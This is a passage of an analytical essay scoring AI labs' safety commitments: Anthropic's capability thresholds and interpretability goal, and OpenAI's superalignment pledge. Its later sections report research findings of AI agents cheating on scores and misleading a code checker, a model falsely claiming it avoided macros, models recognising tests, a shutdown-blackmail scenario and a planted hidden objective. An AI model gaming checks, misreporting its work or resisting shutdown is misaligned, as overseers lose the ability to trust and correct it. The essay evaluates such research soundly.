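Karnofsky's point about risk assessment is good, because the whole design depends on somebody being willing to announce that a model has crossed the line. But according to thezvi, another commentator argued that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure capabilities when the result might be expensive, its experiment in self-regulation has failed. GovAI thinks that openly dropping the pledge was better than keeping it and either falling behind or inventing reasons why the extra risk was small. That seems right if Anthropic was never going to pause. The dated goals may well get more safety work done, but the company can now meet every date and still be too late, so they do not replace the protection that the pledge gave the margin.

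### How each design fails

AI can reach the capability level a project is preparing for before the project's target date, without the project's own schedule showing it. The team in the worked example would have looked on time throughout 2026 because its progress didn't depend on METR's measurements. Moving the date earlier is also difficult once staff and budgets depend on it, because it means taking people from other work.

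With a threshold, people argue about whether a model has reached it, and the arguments get worse as the stakes rise. A good threshold is also hard to write, as Anthropic's for automated research and development shows. In version 3.0, a model crosses it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised this in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but something else slows it down, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July decision is defensible because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, but very capable research models could exist without crossing it.

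Work on a safeguard tied to a capability level can also start too late. Developers feel little urgency when the threshold is far off, especially if nobody has decided what the safeguard should be. Anthropic's protections for ASL-4 and above were still largely undefined in February 2026, nine months after it activated ASL-3. If a safeguard takes six months to build and work starts only when a model reaches the threshold, the safeguard will be six months late unless the developer holds the model back.

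Other plans share this weakness. GovAI counts eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Individual researchers have also organised their plans by capability. In his 2024 essay *The Checklist*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman divides the work into periods before, during and after the arrival of AI that could transform the world, without tying the tasks to calendar years. Readers can use such a plan whether AI progresses quickly or slowly, but can't tell from it whether the current period's work is behind schedule.

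### Combining the two

The simplest repair is to set an earlier trigger, at which work has to begin. If the trigger is *k* doublings below the dangerous level and the work takes *L* days, then

$$\text{margin} = k\,d - L$$

If work on a safeguard starts when models reach four hours, it starts two doublings before the 16-hour threshold. A safeguard that takes 180 days to build would then be ready 234 days early if horizons double every 207 days, about two months early if they double every four months, and two days late if they double every 89 days. An early trigger gives the least time when progress is fastest, so it should be set for a fast pace rather than the average one.

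In its original testing rules, Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and also after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power it would have needed to train the model without better methods. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of triggering a warning at one test, and its effective compute would grow fourfold before the next. It would then be within a factor of 1.5 of the dangerous level. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the model would reach that level about nine weeks later.

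The three-month rule was useful because it would catch improvements that came from better tools rather than more training. But Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in version 2.0 because it found that testing so often left too little time to test thoroughly and improve its methods.

Developers can also set dates by working backwards from a forecast. In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* which safety measures would be needed if AI could replace a top AI researcher by 2027. Anthropic's roadmap uses similar reasoning. According to thezvi, the company expects that automated research and development could arrive as soon as early 2027 and plans to have achieved most of its goals by then. If it arrived on 1 March 2027, goals achieved on 1 January would be two months early, but the security improvements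 due on 1 July would be four months late. If the forecast changes, the dates stay the same unless Anthropic changes them.

A goal could instead include a rule that moves its date automatically. Suppose the owner of the 16-hour safeguard had promised in February 2025 to finish it 152 days before models were due to reach 16 hours, based on METR's latest published doubling time. With the 207-day figure, the deadline would have been 1 January 2027, the same as before. When METR published the 89-day figure on 29 January 2026, the deadline would have moved to 16 September 2025, so the team would already have been 135 days late. Even a four-month doubling time would have put the deadline six days before METR published that figure.

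A deadline in the past would have been useful because it would have shown the owner, eleven months before the original date, that the plan was failing. The owner could then have added staff or settled for a simpler safeguard. A fixed date would have given no such warning. Since the rule was public from the start, moving the date would not count as restating the goal.

Someone other than the owner should make the forecast, because the owner could postpone a deadline by predicting slower AI progress. In version 1.0 Anthropic promised to forecast each model's capabilities before training it, but only internally, and it did not commit to acting on the result. It would also help to move the date earlier after a single forecast but later only after two or three agree, because a team that relaxes after one slow estimate may not be able to make up the time.

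A rule of this kind cannot recover lost time, so the owner needs to say in advance what it will do if the deadline moves to a date that has already passed and extra staff cannot close the gap. The only certain way to keep the margin from becoming negative is to hold back the next model, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023.

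## OpenAI's four-year superalignment goal

To meet its July 2027 target, OpenAI planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power to align increasingly capable models.

OpenAI described three steps towards the first automated researcher:

1. Develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to evaluate. AI systems would help to evaluate other AI systems (scalable oversight), and the team would study how models behave on tasks that nobody can supervise (generalisation).
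2. Check that the resulting model is aligned, by automating the search for bad behaviour and for problems in the model's internal workings.
3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the team's methods detect the worst kinds of misalignment.

None of these steps had its own deadline or criterion for success, so a reader in 2025 could not tell whether the plan was on schedule. OpenAI also chose a harder goal than aligning AI of roughly human ability. It was so unsure how fast the technology would progress that it decided to prepare for much more capable systems.

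### The computing pledge

OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superalignment. Kahn (2024), in the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said there were never clear metrics for calculating this amount and gave three possible readings of the promise. In the table, 100% stands for all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, running for one year.

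| Reading | Owed by mid-May 2024 | Owed by July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | about 17% | 80% |
| 5% every year | about 4% | 20% |
| 1% or 2% a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1–2% | 20% |

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. It depended on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassesses every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. If these accounts are right, OpenAI fell far short of the pledge on the first reading, which is probably the one most people had in mind. On the third reading, a team with 1% or 2% would have been on schedule. But a pledge that lets a company hold back nearly all the computing power until the fourth year does little for researchers, who need results from early experiments to decide what to try later.

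OpenAI did not respond to Fortune, but it did reply to a letter from US senators. In the letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), the senators asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on AI safety research. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI said that it would keep its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, and that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

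OpenAI's answer was half right. In 2023 it had called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute, so it never reserved all the computing power for one group. But it had promised that power for superintelligence alignment, which it described as separate from its work on the safety of current models. "Safety-related research" could include both, so OpenAI could keep its promise by testing and filtering its existing products, without doing anything extra about superintelligence. This makes the pledge a restated commitment, even though OpenAI presented its answer as a clarification.

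OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the amount. It clearly keeps records of this kind, because in September 2026 it reported that the share of its chips allocated to one class of models had fallen by 59.2% in a week.

### Why the team ended

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months into the four-year period. The company told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research.

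Leike explained his resignation in a series of public posts, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that its research was getting harder to do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, thanked him and set out an approach that, as Kahn describes it, put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was currently developing than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. So the two sides may have disagreed about research strategy as well as resources.

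Another explanation is political. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. Altman was back within days, but Sutskever never returned to work. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about computing power, and five of them said the shortage got worse after the board crisis. One source disagreed, saying the problems had existed from the beginning.

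The lesson from this case depends on when the shortage began. If it began after November, the team mainly suffered from losing its sponsor, and OpenAI might have kept the pledge in a calmer year. If it began in July, the pledge never changed how OpenAI allocated its computing power, and the crisis only worsened an existing shortage. Nobody outside the company can tell which is true without the quarterly budgets.

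This case history can establish the order of events, and it counts against the claim that a public pledge guarantees resources, but it cannot show what would have happened otherwise. The team might have failed even with its full share, since nobody knew how to do what it was attempting. It might also have received even less if OpenAI had never announced a number. The witnesses may be biased, because people close to a struggling project may find it easier to blame the budget than the ideas. However, several of Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company by talking to him, so they are less likely to have done so lightly.

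### What the team produced

Five months after the announcement, the team published its best-known experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). People will one day have to supervise models smarter than themselves, but no such models existed yet, so the researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong model in place of the superintelligence.

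They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much stronger model on these imperfect labels. Finally, they trained the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. The result is the share of the gap that the strong model closes despite its poor teacher:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

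Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the answers right and the strong model gets 80% with perfect supervision. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 75%. A strong model that copied the weak model's answers, mistakes included, would recover none of the gap.

The strong models almost always did better than their supervisors. This is probably because a strong model has already learned much of what it needs in its original training, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do.

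On 22 language tasks, the largest model typically recovered about 25% of the gap when the smallest one supervised it. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to make the large model more confident in its own answers, even where they disagreed with the small model's labels. This raised the figure to nearly 80%.

Results were weaker on the other two kinds of task. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors produced almost no gain, although passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped. The third task was reward modelling, or training a model to predict which of several chatbot answers people will prefer. Developers use such models to align real chatbots, so this test was the closest to the team's actual problem. The strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

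The experiment may also have been easier than the real problem. The strong models had read a great deal of text by people who were good at these tasks, but a superhuman model could not have read examples of superhuman work. A future model may also be better at imitating human mistakes than these models were at imitating a small model's mistakes. While developing their methods, the researchers often checked them against the correct answers, which nobody will have for tasks beyond human ability. They reduced this last problem by holding back their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

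The researchers measured accuracy and did not test whether a strong model would resist its supervisor, so Kahn is too generous in describing the experiment as getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. They called their methods proofs of concept and concluded that superalignment would need "qualitatively new techniques". The experiment was a good result for five months' work, but it addressed only half of the first of OpenAI's three steps.

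In December 2023, OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers working on generalisation, scalable oversight, interpretability and related problems. Grants can outlast the team that awards them, but funding work towards the goal is not evidence of progress.

### What happened to the work

OpenAI later closed two more teams with related names. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in court that she learned at the end of 2024 that the company would dissolve the team. She left because she saw no other job there that would let her do the work she wanted. She also recalled hearing then that the Superalignment team would be disbanded, but reports from the time date that to May 2024, so her memory of the date is probably wrong.

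OpenAI created a mission alignment team in September 2024 and has since disbanded it too, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team had seven employees, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". Its job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, not to research how to supervise a superintelligence, so it did not replace the Superalignment team.

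OpenAI may have continued the research after these closures, since it moved people to other teams or let them apply to join one. In 2026 it said that it had moved safety work deeper into how it develops each model. But Leike and Sutskever, who signed the 2023 announcement, had left the company by then.

The month he left OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic and started a team there to work on scalable oversight, generalisation and automated alignment research. This was largely the plan he had written at OpenAI, without the four-year deadline. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the main researchers on the weak-to-strong experiment, also moved to Anthropic.

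### Automated alignment researchers in 2026

Three years after OpenAI's announcement, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) described a system that does part of what OpenAI had planned. Its AI agents, built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to correct ten faults in other models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), giving in to jailbreaks, and power seeking.

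For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. After another AI system checked the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. It could then read the other agents' results and try again.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed on three to five tests. They combined the results using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test hidden from the agents. The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden test for all ten faults, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger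 models.

These improvements are far from a complete solution. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

The researchers also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours per idea to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. This cost roughly $130 in AI usage, at about $4 an hour for each agent, excluding the price of the chips. The researchers paid the participants $150 an hour.

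Chen and colleagues admit that the contest was uneven. The people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could test one method after another and learn from the results. The best agent score was also the highest of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated it. On three of the seven faults, every human idea scored zero, so the agents needed only a positive score to win. The study is good evidence that AI can now search quickly through possible methods, but it does not show that the agents are better researchers than people who have the same chance to experiment.

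The agents meet part of the 2023 description of an automated alignment researcher, because they do the main work of a research project without a person directing each step. But people still chose the faults and the tests, and Chen and colleagues deliberately picked faults that existing tests could measure. OpenAI's problem was how to align models on tasks that people cannot evaluate. Chen and colleagues name scalable oversight, part of OpenAI's first step, as an example of the harder work their study leaves out.

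OpenAI's second step was to make sure that the automated researcher was aligned, and the results on this are mixed. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight attempts the agent misled the system that approved its code. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating. They warn, however, that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might have cheated more without being caught.

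One smaller experiment came closer to the original idea. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. It raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result is promising, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the same ten faults.

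### OpenAI's dates for automating research

OpenAI now has two dated goals for automating AI research in general, both going back to October 2025. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, who had replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, predicted OpenAI would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028. His statement sounded like a forecast, but OpenAI later called the intern a goal.

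OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It used "intern" to mean an AI system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use AI. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. That is nearly 25 hours, or about one agent running around the clock for each person. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, though OpenAI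 adds that its researchers had far more computing power than in 2025.

Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The agents generally became more successful between January and July. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

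Human intervention does not disqualify the intern, because the definition includes human direction. Task length is a bigger problem, because four to eight hours is at most one working day and OpenAI gave no intervention rate for tasks of several days. OpenAI also did not say what success rate an agent needed to count as an intern. It may well have met the goal, but it chose the measurements and judged the result itself.

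In 2023, OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level alignment researcher and use it to finish the superalignment work by July 2027. It now hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says that such a system could also work on alignment. If this is roughly the system it had in mind in 2023, on this schedule it would arrive eight months after the alignment work was supposed to be finished.

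### The verdict in December 2026

| Goal or commitment | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment by July 2027 | Not yet due | Seven months remain |
| Give 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 to superintelligence alignment | Restated; original wording not yet due | OpenAI widened the purpose to safety in general, and without published figures nobody can check either version |
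| Build an automated research intern by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements | OpenAI set no public pass mark |
| Build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Not yet due | Fifteen months remain |

OpenAI looks very unlikely to meet its four-year goal. In September it wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself and remains aligned, and that alignment might not keep pace with capabilities. The best public example of an automated alignment researcher works on faults that people can already measure. A breakthrough in the first half of 2027 is possible, particularly with AI agents doing more of the research, but it would leave OpenAI little time to convince the wider research community, which its definition of a solution requires.

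If another company, such as Anthropic, solved the problem by July 2027, the world would have what OpenAI wanted, but OpenAI would not have met its own goal. A scorer should record both facts. Leike had promised to tell the public if OpenAI missed the goal, but his team no longer exists, so OpenAI would have to give that job to someone else.

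## Interpretability that finds most model problems by 2027

OpenAI's superalignment plan included automating the search for problems in a model's internal workings. Anthropic set a date for a similar goal. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that the company aimed to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

### The argument behind the goal

Amodei calls the tool he wants an "MRI for AI". Developers would scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power, for weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit, and for strengths and gaps in its abilities. They would scan it again after retraining, as a doctor rescans a patient to see whether a drug is working.

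Developers can already test how a model behaves, but Amodei does not trust such tests to catch deception. He compares them to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. A deceptive model could give testers the answers they hope for, but its internal workings should be harder to fake.

He described the problem as a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and he thought interpretability was behind. He supported American export controls on chips partly because a one- or two-year lead over China might give researchers time to finish the scanner before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He also pointed out that partial progress helps, since each advance lets developers diagnose more problems. A scanner that found a third of them would be useful even though Anthropic would have missed its goal.

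In early 2025, interpretability methods were far from being able to find most of a model's problems. Most neurons in a language model respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts, which had frustrated researchers' hopes of reading a model neuron by neuron. They made progress with sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing that finds combinations of neurons that represent a single concept. Anthropic had found more than 30 million such concepts, or features, in its Claude 3 Sonnet model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so Anthropic had found perhaps 3% at best. It had also traced a small number of the millions of circuits he expected to exist, which are the chains of features through which a model produces an answer.

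### What the sentence leaves open

Almost every word in the goal has an easier and a harder reading.

| Wording | Easier reading | Harder reading |
|---|---|---|
| "by 2027" | By 31 December 2027 | By 1 January 2027 |
| "model problems" | Faults that researchers planted | Faults that arose naturally, including kinds nobody has thought of |
| "most" | More than half | Nearly all the serious ones |
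| "reliably" | In a majority of audits | In almost every audit, with few false alarms |
| "interpretability can detect" | It helps auditors who also use other methods | It finds what behavioural tests miss |
| Which models (not stated) | Small or older ones | The most capable ones, before release |

Amodei named no month, so "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, which gives Anthropic either 20 or 32 months from the essay's publication. A scorer should record a verdict for each deadline.

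"Most" is harder to measure, because nobody knows the total number of problems in a model. If auditors find 40, they cannot tell whether the model had 50 or 500. Counting every problem equally would also be a mistake, since a scanner that found a hundred harmless quirks but missed one plan to deceive the model's developers would have found 99% of the problems.

The last two rows matter most for safety. Amodei wanted interpretability because behavioural tests can fail, so a method that finds only what those tests would find does not serve his purpose. The danger he described comes from the most capable models, so success on a small model would be only a start.

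### Turning the goal into a test

The total is known if somebody plants the faults. One team deliberately trains faults into some models and leaves others clean, and a second team looks for the faults without being told what they are. American government programmes have tested detectors of backdoors, which are hidden triggers in a model, in much the same way. Two numbers then describe how well the auditors did:

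$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{faulty models whose fault the auditors identify}}{\text{all faulty models}}$$

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{clean models in which the auditors report a fault}}{\text{all clean models}}$$

Both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are necessary, because auditors who call every model deceptive will catch all the deceptive ones. False alarms also matter more when real faults are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 200 models have a serious fault, and that auditors flag 80% of the faulty models and 10% of the others. They will find 8 faulty models and raise 19 false alarms, so fewer than a third of their warnings will be right.

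Small tests can't establish much. In another invented example, auditors find 17 of 20 planted faults, or 85%, against a target of 80%. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result, runs from about 62% to 97%. A method whose true rate is only 70% would do at least this well about one time in nine. The result therefore supports the claim that the method finds most faults, in the sense of more than half, but doesn't establish that it finds 80%.

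With 20 planted faults, the auditors would have to find all of them to show a detection rate of at least 80%, because finding 19 leaves the lower end of the interval at 75%. If they found 85% of the faults, they would need around 250 faults to show the same thing. The calculation also assumes that the planted faults are a fair sample of the faults people care about. If all 20 were varieties of sycophancy, the result would be no evidence that the auditors could find power seeking.

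Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Auditors in such a test usually know that something is wrong and keep looking until they find it. The training that plants a fault can also leave detectable changes in the model. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks that training on a narrow subject tends to distort a model's internals, for example by keeping that subject active all the time. He raises this concern in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert reviews of an Anthropic paper. A natural fault that developed gradually, among millions of unrelated training examples, might distort the internals much less.

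### The auditing game

Amodei's best evidence for the goal was an exercise in which a red team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and several blue teams tried to work out what it was. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. This showed that the tools could help, but one faulty model is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

Anthropic has used the same model in later experiments, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how it works. The model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective involving reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Researchers trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. The biases ranged from favoring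 chocolate in recipes to disfavoring advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win the game, an auditor has to discover that the model is exploiting known errors in reward models, not just list its odd habits.

Anthropic later gave the job to AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, they succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The first autoencoder may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Auditors of a real model don't know which documents are incriminating, and there might not be any.

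### Turning activations into text

In May 2026 Anthropic tried to remove this dependence with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. One copy of the model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, on the assumption that such descriptions must contain the important information.

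Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to find a hidden objective planted in a model, without access to the data used to plant it. The agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of its attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

That is a big improvement, but 12% to 15% is the share of attempts that succeeded on a single fault, so it doesn't measure what share of different faults the method would find. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, repeating the audit 20 times would find the fault at least once about 94% of the time. But about 17 of the 20 reports would miss it, and the auditor would need some way to tell which were right.

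Some details of the experiment also made the task easier than a real audit:

- The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they tried a later layer, the descriptions still mentioned individual biases but not reward models.
- The planted documents gave the fault a name. Some of the descriptions mentioned the Oxford study itself, which is a very specific clue that a natural fault would be unlikely to provide.
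- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They had a reason, since the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it makes comparison with earlier results difficult.

In another version of the experiment, agents could search the documents from the first stage of training. They often found the Oxford study almost immediately by searching for "reward model", which was enough to win the game, and the new tool gave them no advantage. Interpretability was most valuable when the agent had no training data, which is closer to the situation Amodei was worried about.

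### What audits of real models found

Anthropic has also used the tool on models it was about to release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions showed that the model had started treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. This is some of the best evidence for the goal, because nobody had planted the fault and the researchers could check the explanation. But the faulty behaviour was visible without the tool, which helped to diagnose the problem but did not detect it.

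In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without macros, which are a kind of shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line claiming that it had not. The tool's descriptions suggested that the line was meant to mislead the grader.

The tool has also produced evidence that models recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic found signs of this in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding. The figure was 26% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in ordinary conversations. Behavioural testing can miss this problem, and if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

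Nobody can check these percentages directly, because there is no record of what a model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the measure moved in the right direction. It generally fell when they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, and rose when they altered the model's activations to make it more suspicious. They also looked for false alarms in 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. The tool flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing tests. On one blackmail test, however, the tool detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it.

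The descriptions also often include details that the original text does not contain, and the reconstructed activations captured only 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activations. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across several descriptions and then try to confirm them by other methods. The tool produces hundreds of words for each activation, so running it on everything a model reads and writes would take too much computation.

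### The July 2026 paper

Anthropic's next method required far fewer resources. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in an activation would affect the words a model is likely to produce, now or later. Averaging this effect over 1,000 pieces of text gives a general translation from activations to words. The lens then converts any activation into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it produces them.

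Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on the model from the auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even on a question like "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. But the researchers knew which two words to count, and an auditor who didn't would have to pick them out from a list of mostly ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

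They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" far more often than in a clean version, which had almost none. But many of these words already appeared after the model had read documents about cheating and before it had practised cheating, so the lens may have been picking up what the model had read as well as what it was inclined to do. Practice strengthened the signal, and later safety training weakened it without removing it.

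The most important experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the researchers had not planted a fault. In a fictional scenario, the model reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71% of them it said the situation looked like a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals for words like "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

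A behavioural test alone would have given this model a perfect score, so the experiment supports Amodei's reason for looking inside models. Nanda is more cautious, because suppressing a word's signal also makes the model less likely to write that word, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects some of the effect to be real. In most of the altered runs, the model refused on ethical grounds to blackmail anyone.

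Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an automated auditor to judge 18 claims about six transcripts. It did about as well as an auditor with natural language autoencoders on four transcripts and clearly worse on the other two. On one of those two, the unexpected Russian answer, it scored 6.0 out of 10 and the other auditor scored 9.9. The right answers came from the earlier study with natural language autoencoders, so the test measures how far the two tools agree, and both could score well by making the same mistake.

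Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens is a complete scanner. A model can carry out well-practised tasks without using the signals that the lens reads, and they acknowledge that well-practised misbehaviour might also escape it. That would be a serious gap, because a habit of deception that training had rewarded thousands of times could be among the hardest to detect.

### Nanda's objection

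The paper impressed Nanda, and his group reproduced some of its main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, but could not reproduce those on poetry and arithmetic. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations that an auditor had not considered. But he does not expect it to flag everything important, and he predicts many false positives. He adds that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar". If he is right, Anthropic was still well short of its goal in July 2026, unless the goal is read in the easiest way.

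Nanda had made a broader argument after Amodei's essay came out. He once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get very reliable safeguards, but he now thinks that view holds behavioural methods to a higher standard than interpretability, when both have deep flaws. Finding a sign of deception is informative, but a researcher who finds none can't tell whether the model is honest or the tool missed the deception. Ruling out deception would require understanding nearly everything in the model, and the tools leave a lot unexplained.

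Nanda still wants researchers to use interpretability, but in combination with other imperfect methods, such as reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, or setting traps that might expose a deceptive model. Different methods are likely to miss different things, so a deceptive model is more likely to be caught when they are used together. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in a similar direction during 2025, from trying to reverse-engineer models completely towards tools that help with practical tasks.

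One reply to Nanda is that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood, which would exclude any hidden deception. Another researcher agreed in principle but noted that existing explanations covered at most about half of even the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain. Current tools may also reproduce parts of a model's behaviour without explaining them, so deception could remain in the part researchers think they understand.

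A better reply is that companies polish what a commercial chatbot says far more than researchers polish what their test models say. Behavioural methods that work in the laboratory might therefore fail on real products, while the models' internals remain informative. Written reasoning may also become less useful. Nanda himself expects more capable models to do more of their thinking without writing it down, which is one reason he wants better tools for reading activations.

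The disagreement is partly about how much reliability is enough. Nanda was asking for something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, whereas Anthropic's goal could be met with a detection rate of 60% or 80%. Anthropic could therefore meet its goal even if Nanda is right that interpretability will never be a sufficient safeguard.

### The verdict in December 2026

The goal is not yet due on either reading of the date, but on the stricter one Anthropic has only weeks left and looks very unlikely to meet the deadline. None of the experiments above measures a detection rate over a wide range of faults. The clearest result from a test with a known answer is a success rate of 12% to 15% on one fault in a small model.

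The target of the end of 2027 is more realistic if "most" means more than half of planted faults. The tools that Amodei described in April 2025 produced complex results that trained researchers still had to interpret carefully, although AI could already help label features. By July 2026, automated auditors could use tools that return readable text or lists of words. Finding most natural faults in the most capable models by the end of 2027 still seems unlikely, and it would be hard to prove even if it happened.

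An outside team could settle the easier version by planting at least 20 faults of different kinds in current models and mixing in clean models. The team would choose faults that behavioural tests miss, and Anthropic's auditors would submit their findings before learning what had been planted. Identifying 15 of 20 faults would just be enough to establish a detection rate above half. The team would need more than 20 clean models, because even if the auditors raised no false alarms on 20, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

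For natural faults, Anthropic could publish its interpretability findings before each release and list the serious problems discovered afterwards. If the findings had identified most of those problems, without a much larger number of false alarms, Anthropic would have met the goal in the sense that matters for safety.

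## Promised safety frameworks and evaluations, counted by outsiders

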